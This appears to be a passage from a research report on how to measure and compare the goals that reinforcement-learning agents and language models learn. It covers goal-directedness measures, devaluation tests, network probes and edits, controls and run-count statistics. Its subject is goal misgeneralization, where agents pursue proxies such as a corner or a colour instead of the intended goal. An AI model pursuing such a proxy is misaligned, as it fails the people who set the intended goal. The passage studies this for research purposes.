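where η is the weight that the experimenter gives each goal or rule before seeing any behaviour. If agent and device are equally plausible at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its test trajectories.

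Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate goals were each accessible square and the location of the true goal, wherever it was. The candidate devices could respond only to the kind of square they faced in the direction of their last move. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
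|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to a goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved (misgeneralizes) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets the one path it knows (incapable) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure distinguished the policy that had lost its skill from the one that kept its skill but went to the wrong place. But the researchers wrote the four behaviours by hand instead of training networks to produce them, so the check covers only clear cases. The policy that misgeneralizes and the one that succeeds everywhere also both score 0.9999, so an experimenter has to compare the likelihoods of individual goals to find out which one an agent pursues.

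### Sixteen choices out of twenty

Suppose an agent faces 20 mazes, each with a fork between a yellow gem and a red line, and takes the gem's side 16 times. If an agent that seeks colour follows its goal 90% of the time, the likelihood of these choices is 0.9¹⁶ × 0.1⁴. If the agent picks sides at random, the likelihood is 0.5²⁰. The ratio is

(0.9¹⁶ × 0.1⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 19

An experimenter who at first thought the two explanations equally likely should now give colour-seeking a probability of about 95%. That figure depends heavily on the assumed 90%.

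| How often a colour-seeking agent is assumed to follow its goal | Likelihood relative to random choice |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.6 |
| 70% | 28 |
| 80% | 47 |
| 90% | 19 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 0.009 |

If the assumed rate is 99%, the same 16 choices count as strong evidence against colour-seeking, because a nearly perfect agent would hardly ever make four mistakes. Using a fixed rate could therefore distort a comparison of algorithms. If PPO agents act more randomly than Q-learning agents, a researcher who assumes 99% would classify many of the PPO agents as having no goal.

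Orseau and colleagues average the likelihood over all rates from 0 to 100%, so they don't have to choose one. Here, that makes the agent's choices about 10 times as likely under colour-seeking as under random choice. But with only two options, shape-seeking gets the same ratio, because an agent that follows colour 20% of the time looks the same as one that follows shape 80% of the time. Averaging only over rates above 50% solves this, giving ratios of about 21 for colour-seeking and 0.07 for shape-seeking.

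Leaving a goal off the list does more damage. Suppose the gem was the nearer object in 15 of the 20 mazes, and the agent took it in all 15 and in one of the other five. The agent therefore went to the nearer object 19 times out of 20. If an agent follows its goal 90% of the time, these choices are 729 times as likely under a goal of reaching the nearer object as under colour-seeking. An experimenter who had listed only colour and shape would have missed this. More data would make the error worse, since 200 choices in the same proportions would raise the ratio for colour over random choice from 19 to nearly 8 trillion.

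A longer list of candidate goals is not always better. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed if the list includes the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces. Langosco and colleagues concede that useful prior weights for goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

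*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural and internal tests both assume that someone can list the possible goals in advance, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Comparing algorithms doesn't require an objective measure. If two groups of agents trained with different algorithms face the same mazes and one group reaches the gem far more often, the groups differ, whatever the goal is called. The objection does apply to naming the goal, since the agents that seemed to prefer colour were relying on one colour channel.

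### Letting the data set the error rate

MacDermott and colleagues propose *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, a measure that models an agent at whichever level of competence best fits its actions. For a given goal, the model agents are the most random policies that achieve each possible average return, and they range from aimless to perfect. The score is the average log-likelihood of the real agent's actions under the best-fitting model, minus their log-likelihood under random choice.

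In their example, a mouse moves towards cheese with probability 0.8 when it could go left or right. The best-fitting model also has a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 per choice, the maximum for a choice between two options. The agent that took the gem 16 times out of 20 scores 0.19 per choice, or 3.9 over all 20 choices. This total is the natural logarithm of 47, the ratio in the table above. No assumed rate can give a higher ratio.

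The score doesn't distinguish seeking the gem from avoiding it. An agent that avoids the gem 16 times out of 20 also gets 0.19, so the experimenter has to record separately whether the agent sought or avoided it. The score also depends on the level. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four, perfect agents scored lower, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if an early move takes them to different parts of the maze. These last two effects are reasons to score every agent on the same levels, from the same starting squares.

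Another approach replaces the model agents with trained ones. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns one policy per candidate goal from possibly imperfect demonstrations and scores new behaviour under each policy. For the maze, an experimenter could train one group of reference agents on levels that reward only yellow objects and another on levels that reward only lines. But if all the reference agents learned with PPO, they would share the PPO arm's habits and, for that reason alone, fit its behaviour better than the other arms' behaviour. Each arm would therefore need reference agents trained with its own algorithm.

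### Changing one feature at a time

The agent that went to the nearer object would have been easy to detect. If the experimenter reruns each maze with the gem and the line swapped, each object is nearer in exactly half the tests, so an agent that always goes to the nearer one will take the gem half the time. Mirror images of the mazes would reveal a habit of turning left.

Arghal and colleagues tested their language model agent on grids they had reflected, rotated, or altered by swapping the start with the goal, all of which leave the shortest path the same length. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. Adding a key that opened nothing affected the agent more. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another test, where two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them,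 the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues compared those runs with runs on an otherwise identical grid that had no key. The same comparison would help explain the detours for surplus keys in the keys-and-chests task. If the agent takes the same detour after the experimenter removes the key, the key did not cause the detour.

Some agents pursue different goals in different mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner forked at some square. Always predicting that the agent would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A regression was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: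 from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for path length, so cheese that was close on the screen attracted the agent even when walls made the path to it long.

A single percentage therefore describes an agent only on a given set of mazes. Agents in two arms might both choose the cheese 70% of the time on average, even if those in one arm do so at that rate at every distance and those in the other do so only when it is near. An experimenter should plot the choices against distance before concluding that two arms have learned the same goal.

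### Making the reward worthless

Animal researchers use another test, called *outcome devaluation*. The experimenter trains an animal to work for food, then makes the food worthless in a separate phase, for example by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The animal can then work again, usually without receiving any food, so that it cannot relearn from the result. An animal that works for the food should stop, but according to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), animals with a lot of training often keep working.

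Most of the artificial agents in the experiments described so far would fail this test whatever their goal. One agent, for example, walks through squares A, B and C to a yellow line worth 10, and values going forward from those squares at 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose the experimenter repeatedly places it at C and gives no reward for reaching the line. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate at C falls to about 0.01 after ten visits. The experimenter then switches learning off, puts the agent at A and offers an exit worth 1. A Q-learning agent with a lookup table still values going forward at 8.1, so it sets off for the line. The training at C did not update its value at A, which would change only if the agent walked the route again with learning switched on.

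An agent with a *world model*, a learned prediction of where each action leads, can work out that the path from A no longer leads to a reward, so it takes the exit. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an intermediate design, the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit later situations separately from the reward in each. From A, the stored discounted weight for reaching the line is 0.81, so when the line's reward falls from 10 to 0, the value at A immediately falls from 8.1 to 0. If a wall blocks the path instead, the stored expectations are out of date and the agent walks towards the wall. Testing both a change in reward and a blocked path can therefore distinguish all three designs.

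Failing the devaluation test is weak evidence about which goal an agent learned. By the behavioural definition, an agent has a yellow line as its goal if it can cross any new maze to the line and goes there whatever else is on offer, even if it cannot respond to a change in the line's reward. The test is more relevant to Turner's question of whether an agent seeks reward itself. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes how psychologists often explain the persistence of well-trained animals in the same way, by "cached" action values that the animal uses without consulting a model of its environment. But *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts attribute habits to repetition instead, so even in animals a failed test does not identify the learning rule.

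The devaluation phase also affects the families of algorithms differently. When the reward at the line is 0, plain REINFORCE's update is also 0, so the agent learns nothing, even at C. An actor-critic that predicted 10 has a prediction error of −10 and quickly becomes less likely to go forward from C. A DQN agent's replay buffer may still contain old moves with a reward of 10 at the line, and training on these will repeatedly raise its estimate again. An experimenter who saw only the final choices might attribute these differences to the agents' goals.

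An agent can also pass the test by accident, because an update at C in a neural network spreads to similar situations and may lower the value at A. A control can detect this. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy whose history differs only in the feature under study. They add that when the experiment measures learning, the copies should also share the training procedure's running statistics and stored experience. Here, one copy could visit C and receive nothing for the yellow line, while another visits C and receives nothing for an unrelated blue ring. If both then stop seeking the yellow line from A, the network has not connected the change to the line in particular.

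### Looking inside the network

Two explanations can predict the same behaviour in every test anyone has thought to run. Schulz and Scheuber give an example from animal research. Dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The dogs may have learned that nothing they did mattered, as psychologists thought for decades, or passivity may be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals suppress when they learn that they have control. To distinguish these explanations, researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end their shocks. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but in a new task a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second explanation predicts.

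Artificial networks are much easier to alter. Mini and colleagues looked for activity that tracked the location of the cheese in their maze network, which has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active around the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in other mazes. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

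They could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, which often made it walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average probability per step of moving along the path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits sometimes failed to attract the agent, as did real cheese.

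This is good evidence that one trained network contains a representation of the cheese that guides its actions. To compare algorithms, an experimenter could run the same test on the gem and the line in every agent. Channel 55 in one network does not correspond to channel 55 in another, but the effect of a swap on the agent's next move can be compared even between a Q-network and a policy network. Measuring the effect on actions also helps because some channels may serve only the critic in a PPO network that the actor and critic share.

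A less demanding tool is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activity. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from inside their language model, then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been errors about where things were. But the maps were rough, and their accuracy depended on the type of probe. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of the squares, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%.

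The same method could explain why agents from two experimental arms behave differently in the maze with the gem and the line. If probes find both objects equally well in both arms' networks, but only one arm's agents go to the gem, the agents differ in how they use the information. If probes can't find the line in the networks of the agents that prefer the gem, those agents may not detect it.

Finding an object in a network with a probe does not prove that the agent uses that information. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity at a single layer, in positions where their probes could read the map, the model's choice of action did not change. It changed only when they replaced the activity at all layers together, and only at certain positions in the text. An experimenter who finds the line's position encoded in a network should therefore alter that encoding and watch where the agent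 goes.

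## Controls, number of runs and analysis

A difference between the goals learned in two arms of an experiment may come from the learning algorithm, from some other difference between the arms, or from chance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single rat in a maze, and an algorithm, including settings such as the learning rate, to the subspecies that produces many such rats. "DQN" without any settings is more like a whole species, so an experiment with one version of DQN and one version of PPO supports a claim only about those two versions.

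### What to hold equal

| Factor | How to equalise it | How it could affect the learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Same layers in every arm, with different outputs only where the algorithm needs them | Some networks detect colour more easily than shape |
| Initial weights | Same starting weights for the first run of every arm, and so on | Chance can favour one colour channel from the start |
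| Levels | Same levels in the same order | A few rare levels can separate two goals |
| Exploration | Equally random moves | It decides which objects and routes the agent meets |
| Reuse of data | Same number of updates per move | More reuse gives early experience more weight |
| Discounting | Same γ | It changes the value of distant goals |
| Entropy bonus | None, or the same in every arm | It changes the target |
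| Optimiser | Same type | It affects how features share the credit |
| Tuning effort | Same number of settings tried | A badly tuned arm can look like one with other goals |
| Final return | Same, within a margin fixed in advance | A weak learner leaves more room for a proxy |

Algorithms differ partly in how they explore and reuse data. An experimenter who wants to compare DQN and PPO as engineers use them should leave these differences in place. To study only the update rule, the experimenter has to make exploration and data reuse the same for both algorithms, or vary them one at a time.

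Two arms given the same seed can still get different levels. If one random-number generator supplies both the levels and the exploratory moves, an agent that explores more will use more numbers and get different levels from then on. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends generating the shared conditions once per seed and giving each algorithm a separate generator for its own random choices.

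Agents also finish levels at different speeds. In 100 moves, an agent that needs 4 moves per level plays 25 levels, while one that needs 20 plays only 5. If both train on the same number of levels, the slower agent gets five times as many moves. Patterson and colleagues prefer a fixed number of moves for measuring how quickly agents learn. When only a few rare levels distinguish the goals, the number of levels may matter more, so the experimenter should record both moves and levels.

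The *entropy bonus* is an extra reward for acting unpredictably, which many actor-critic algorithms use to encourage exploration. Suppose an agent chooses once between returns of 1 and 0.99. With a bonus of c times the entropy of its policy, its best policy takes the better option with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.01/c))

This is above 99.99% when c is 0.001 but only 73% when c is 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the lower value of c for their two cheese tasks and the higher value for keys and chests. An arm with a bonus therefore has a slightly different target from an arm without one, so a weak preference in a conflict test may come from the bonus.

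Tuning needs the strictest control. The experimenter should try the same number of settings for each algorithm, judge them only by training return, and use seeds that do not appear in the main experiment. Even then, two good settings of one algorithm could produce different goals. If PPO's best setting gives 70% gem-seekers and its second-best gives 55%, a gap of 15 points between PPO and DQN is no larger than the gap within PPO. Running each algorithm's second-best setting as an extra arm would show whether this happens.

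### The same reward with different levels

The study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which only the method of selecting training levels varied, shows how much experience can matter.

*Domain randomization* draws a new batch of levels at random for each round of training. *Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels and trains the agent on those with the highest estimated regret (shortfall from the best attainable return). Between these rounds, it draws new levels, estimates the agent's regret on them without training, and stores those with the highest estimates. *ACCEL* also makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the edited levels that give high regret.

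The study's two theorems explain why the selection of levels should matter. As before, α is the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and β is the share of test levels that do. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that, on each separating level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return. Training stops at any policy within ε of the best possible result.

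- If training maximises the average return and α ≤ ε, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in the test and falls more than βC short of the best return there.
- If training minimises the worst-case regret, every acceptable policy is within ε of the best return in the test.

The second result holds because some policy is optimal in every level and so has no regret anywhere. An acceptable policy therefore has regret of at most ε on any level or mixture of levels, including the test.

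In the earlier example, where 1% of levels separate the goals, training could stop with a mouse that ignored the intended goal. If every test level separates the goals and C is 0.5, that mouse loses more than 0.5 in the test. An adversary that minimised the mouse's success relative to the best mouse would present only separating levels, so the regret would exceed 0.5 and training would have to continue. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can present any level and that the reward is correct on every level.

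The practical methods only approximate this adversary, and their results varied accordingly. In the corner task, all of them needed far fewer separating levels than domain randomization did. ACCEL did best when it calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. In all three tasks, agents trained with this version learned the intended goal at every nonzero share of separating levels the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. With no separating levels, they failed to learn it unless ACCEL's edits could also move the cheese, which created some separating levels.

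In keys and chests, however, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated the best attainable return from the agent's own past results. Agents rarely earned a high return by chance on the separating levels of this task, so these estimates gave a poor measure of regret. The choice of estimator, one component of the level selector, was enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

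Longer training only partly substituted for better-chosen levels. In the dish task with 0.1% separating levels, agents trained by domain randomization gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million moves. At lower shares, agents trained this way for 1,500 million moves still did worse than agents trained by most regret-based methods for 200 million. That comparison used three seeds.

All the methods used the same number of moves for policy updates, but the regret-based ones collected additional moves to evaluate levels. In the cheese tasks, a regret-based run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

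The same effect could occur unintentionally in a comparison of learning algorithms. Rainbow, for example, replays moves with large prediction errors more often than others. A mouse that heads for an empty corner will tend to produce large errors, so Rainbow may train more than PPO does on the rare levels that separate the goals. If Rainbow then learned to seek the cheese and PPO did not, the selection of data could explain the difference. The risk is smaller when no training level separates the goals, because replay has no such levels to repeat. But agents could still differ in how often they saw the object up close or against a particular background.

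### One recorded dataset for every arm

The most direct way to remove differences in experience is to record one dataset and train every arm on it. The agents' actions then have no effect on their training data, but many agents trained this way fail to learn the task.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents with a Double Q-learning version of DQN. Only the active agent played the game, and both learned from the same batches of its data in the same order. The two had the same architecture but different initial weights. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one. After 100 million moves, the two agents' preferred actions differed in more than 75% of situations on average.

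The likely cause is that the active agent rarely takes actions to which it assigns low values, so the data contain few examples of them. The passive network has to estimate their values from little data, and when an estimate is too high, the agent takes the bad action. An active agent would correct the estimate after trying the action. Ostrovski and colleagues also gave the passive agent the same learning targets as the active one, which removed little of the gap. Even a copy of a trained agent got worse in all but the easiest games when they trained it on data from the frozen original.

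In the maze with the yellow line, recording an agent that often moves at random would help, because the data would then cover bad moves as well as good ones. In the Atari experiments, passive agents did relatively better when the active agent explored more. Letting each agent collect some of its own data also helps. A share of 10 to 20% substantially reduced the gap between passive and active agents, and 50% removed it. But with a 50% share, half the experience would again differ between the arms.

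Policy-gradient algorithms have a further problem, because their updates assume that the learner chose the recorded actions using its current probabilities. The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the learner's probability for the action to the recorded agent's. If the recorded agent turned left 10% of the time and the learner would do so 90% of the time, the ratio is 9. Over four such moves, the ratios multiply to 6,561, so a single episode can outweigh thousands of others. PPO avoids such extremes by ignoring many moves whose ratio is far from 1, so it would learn little from another algorithm's data.

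A recorded dataset therefore favours value-based arms over policy-gradient ones, and also favours the algorithm that recorded it. It is better suited to comparing two plasticity rules within the same value-based agent, since both have the same difficulty learning from data they did not collect.

### Checkpoints with equal return

Alternatively, the experimenter can let every agent collect its own experience, save a copy of each agent at regular intervals, and compare the copies that have reached the same return. This addresses the objection that the arms differ only because one learned less.

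The comparison matches agents by return, so their amounts of training differ. If DQN reaches 95% of the best return after 8 million moves and PPO after 2 million, the DQN agent has had four times as much experience. Agents with equal returns can also have different skills. An agent that solves 90% of levels perfectly and fails the rest has the same average return, 0.9, as one that solves every level slowly and earns 0.9 each time. In a conflict test, the first may often get lost, while the second will reach an object.

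Choosing checkpoints by their measured return introduces another error, because an agent may reach the threshold on a lucky batch of levels. The experimenter can choose the checkpoint with one set of levels and confirm its return with another. Plotting the share of gem-seekers against return for all checkpoints is safer than relying on one threshold. If the two arms follow the same curve at different speeds, they differ only in learning speed. If their curves stay apart up to the highest return, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

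### Swapping the data

A third control trains each algorithm on the data that the other collects. Unlike a fixed dataset, these data change as the agent collecting them improves, so they vary over training roughly as they normally would. In principle, this shows whether a preference comes from the update rule or from the data.

An agent that learns passively may have lost some skill, so it should not be compared directly with one that learns from its own actions. All four groups should therefore learn passively. Agents trained with algorithm A would learn from either another A agent or a B agent, and so would agents trained with B. Suppose the shares of gem-seekers are as follows.

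| Update rule | Data from an A agent | Data from a B agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68% |
| B | 52% | 50% |

The choice of rule changes the share by 18 points and the choice of data by 2, so the rule accounts for most of the difference. If the top row were 70% and 52% and the bottom row 68% and 50%, the data would account for most of it. If the shares were 70% when rule and data match and 50% when they do not, neither would have a consistent effect alone, and agents might need data suited to their own rule.

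Ostrovski and colleagues tried a small version of this. They trained QR-DQN, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, on data from a Double DQN agent. QR-DQN did better than a passive Double DQN agent in some games and worse in others. The update rule therefore affected what agents learned from the same stream of data, but the researchers measured scores, not goals.

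As with recorded data, swapping may make passive agents lose their skill, and policy-gradient agents need corrections for actions they did not choose. Swapping also removes a real effect of the algorithm, which is that an active agent's mistakes determine what it sees next. This feedback is how the cooperating agents in the game against their past selves kept cooperating, and the control can't detect a goal that depends on it.

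### The training run is the unit of analysis

Suppose each arm contains five agents, and each agent plays 1,000 conflict levels. An agent that seeks colour reaches the gem in 80% of levels, and one that seeks shape reaches it by accident in 20%. Arm A has four colour-seekers and arm B has one. The agents in arm A then reach the gem in 68% of their 5,000 levels, and those in arm B in 32%.

The experiment has only ten independent observations, one per training run, because the levels played by one agent all depend on what that agent happened to learn in training. With so few runs, chance could easily put four of the five colour-seekers in one arm. Counting the 10,000 levels as independent would give a standard error of about 1 percentage point for the difference, so the observed gap of 36 points, or 36 standard errors, would look like overwhelming evidence. Krishnamachari calls this mistake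 by its usual name, *pseudoreplication*.

More test levels cannot correct it. Let q be the share of colour-seekers that an algorithm produces. The variance of the average gem rate over n agents, each tested on m levels, is

[0.6² × q(1 − q) + 0.16/m] / n

where 0.6 is the gap between the two kinds of agent and 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2. If q is 0.7 and m is 1,000, the first term is 0.0756 and the second 0.00016. Differences between agents account for 99.8% of the variance, and testing on 100 levels instead of 1,000 would barely matter. Additional computing time should go to training more agents.

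To analyse runs, the experimenter can class each agent as colour-seeking or shape-seeking and compare the counts. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. With five colour-seekers among ten agents, there are 252 equally likely ways to place the five. Of these, 25 put four in arm A and one in arm B, and one puts all five in arm A. Counting the equally uneven splits in the other direction gives

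p = 2 × (25 + 1) / 252 ≈ 0.21

A result of 4 against 1 is weak evidence of any difference. If the true shares were 70% and 50%, five runs per algorithm would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 4% of the time. Two batches of five runs under the same algorithm, with a true share of 70%, would differ by at least 40 percentage points about 30% of the time.

This problem has misled researchers who compare scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings and different seeds, split into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), even though only the seeds differed.

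### How many runs

For two arms with true shares p₁ and p₂, and their average p̄, the number of runs needed per arm is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80% *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 70% and 50%, the formula gives (1.36 + 0.57)² / 0.04, or about 93 runs per arm. A run in the small maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek takes 40 minutes of GPU time, so two arms would take 124 hours.

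| Aim | Runs per arm | GPU hours for two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 90% from 50% | 20 | 27 |
| Tell 70% from 50% | 93 | 124 |
| Tell 70% from 60% | 356 | 475 |
| Show that two arms near 70% differ by less than 10 points | 360 | 480 |
| See a 1-in-500 outcome with 95% probability | 1,500 | 2,000 |

These figures are approximate. Fisher's exact test is somewhat stricter than the formula assumes and would need about 103 runs per arm instead of 93. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains the equivalent calculation for average scores and warns that a test's error rates can be inaccurate when the results violate its assumptions. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 seeds for most experiments and describes 30 as comfortable. With 30 runs per arm, an experimenter would detect a difference between 70% and 50% only about a third of the time.

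Starting both runs in each pair from the same weights and levels can reduce the number of runs needed. The experimenter then looks only at pairs in which the two agents learned different goals, to see which algorithm produced the colour-seeker more often. If the agents in a pair agree no more often than chance, pairing doesn't reduce the number. If they agree 70% of the time, about 57 pairs are enough. A pilot can estimate the rate of agreement, which would also show how far the starting weights and levels determine the goal.

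Classing agents also discards information. An agent that takes the gem in 55% of levels counts the same as one that takes it in 95%. If most agents have mild preferences, the experimenter should compare each agent's gem rate directly. For paired runs, Krishnamachari gives the approximation

n ≈ 8 / (Δ/s)²

where Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences between pairs. With Δ at 10 points and s at 15, 18 pairs would do.

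Using several conflict tests increases the number of runs needed, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. With five tests, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and telling 70% from 50% then takes about 139 runs per arm. Choosing one main test in advance avoids this increase.

### Runs that fail

Leaving out agents that get lost in the conflict test can create or hide a difference between algorithms. Suppose arm A has 66 colour-seekers, 29 shape-seekers and 5 agents that get lost, while arm B has 42, 28 and 30. Among the competent agents, 69% in arm A and 60% in arm B seek colour. But if all the lost agents in arm B would have sought colour with a little more skill, colour-seekers would make up 72% of that arm, and if none would have, they would make up 42%. We therefore can't tell from these results which algorithm produces more colour-seekers.

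Krishnamachari advises experimenters to write down their exclusion rules before running anything, report how many runs they excluded, and give the results with and without them. In this example, the most reliable finding is that 30 agents got lost in one arm and 5 in the other. Excluding runs also shrinks the sample, so if 30% of runs fail, an arm needs about 133 runs to leave 93 competent agents.

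### Showing that two arms agree

If two arms of 93 runs both produce 70% colour-seekers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with a difference of 10 points as well as with no difference. To claim that the arms agree, the experimenter must choose before seeing the results the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin in both directions.

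For a margin of 10 points and true shares of 70% in both arms, the number of runs per arm is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 360

This uses a 90% interval, the usual choice for equivalence tests. The 95% interval that Krishnamachari uses would require about 440 runs. Evidence that algorithms converge on the same goal therefore requires many more runs than evidence of a 20-point difference.

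The same reasoning applies when a gap between the arms seems to disappear with matched data. If the difference is significant when agents collect their own data but not when they share it, the second result may be due to chance, so the experimenter has to test whether the gap itself changed. If the shares are 70% and 50% with separate data and 60% in both arms with matched data, detecting that change takes about 185 runs in each of four groups, for a total of 740 runs or 493 GPU hours. The passive agents would also have to remain competent.

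Rare goals require the most runs to study. A goal that arises in 1 in 500 runs appears at least once in n runs with probability 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 1,500 runs. If a particular goal never appears in 93 runs, the algorithm could still produce that goal in about 3% of runs.

### What each result would establish

The conclusions below assume that the agents remained competent in the conflict test and that the experimenter chose the test and margins in advance.

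| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A gap that remains with matched data and at equal return | The update rule affects which goal agents learn, for this task, network and choice of settings |
| A gap that disappears when the data are matched, with a significant change in the gap | The algorithms lead to different goals through the experience they gather, which is not evidence about credit assignment |
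| A gap that appears only with matched data | The rules respond differently to the same data, but normal training hides or corrects the difference |
| A gap between final agents that disappears at equal return | One arm had learned more than the other |
| A gap early in training that disappears as both arms approach the best return | The algorithms reach the same goals at different speeds |
| A gap no larger than the one between two good settings of the same algorithm | The settings matter, and the choice of algorithm may not |
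| No significant gap, with an interval wider than the margin | None, because the experiment was too small |
| An interval entirely within the margin | The algorithms produce this goal at similar rates on this task, although individual agents may still differ |
| One agent with an unusual goal in one arm | That algorithm can produce the goal, but the other may do so as often |
| Many more lost agents in one arm | The algorithms differ in how well their skills transfer, and their goals remain uncertain |

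## Running the comparison on language models

The agents in most of the experiments described so far began with random weights, so any goals they pursued had to form during training. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, and usually to follow instructions, before it receives its first reward. It can already distinguish old from heavy and may tend to consider one before the other. A learning algorithm may therefore do little more than select among goals that the model can already pursue.

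### Selecting among existing dispositions

Suppose a model in a text-based warehouse has to bring one crate to the loading bay. The rewarded crate is always both the oldest and the heaviest. Before training, the model looks for the oldest crate in 30% of attempts, looks for the heaviest in 10%, and brings a wrong crate in the other 60%. Looking for the oldest or the heaviest crate earns a reward of 1, and bringing a wrong crate earns 0.

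One algorithm collects many successful attempts and trains the model until it reproduces them. Three quarters of the successes came from looking for the oldest crate, so the trained model does that 75% of the time. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that this is the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. They measure distance by the *KL divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

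where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. The 75:25 policy lies ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, from the start. A model that always looked for the oldest crate would be just as successful but would lie ln(1/0.3), or 1.20, away.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges on the closest successful policy under certain conditions. Their argument treats training as a series of rounds in which the model fully fits its own successful answers. Ordinary training takes small steps instead, and this can change the result. If the model keeps a separate score for each plan and follows the exact policy gradient, each step changes a plan's score by

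β × π(plan) × (reward for the plan − average reward)

so a common plan gains more than a rare one that earns the same reward. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, about 96% of the successes come from looking for the oldest crate. The two procedures had the same starting model and reward, yet one preserved the model's original leaning and the other amplified it. In both cases the starting model determined which plan came out ahead.

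An experimenter can test this by changing the starting model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) raises or lowers the probability of a chosen sentence before reinforcement learning begins. In one version, the model first trains on the sentence in 20% of examples and on unrelated film quotations in the rest. The same method could produce one warehouse model that favours age and another that favours weight.

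Experiments with random rewards show how much the starting model can matter. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. Qwen's training data may have included the test, since the model could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each one, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%.

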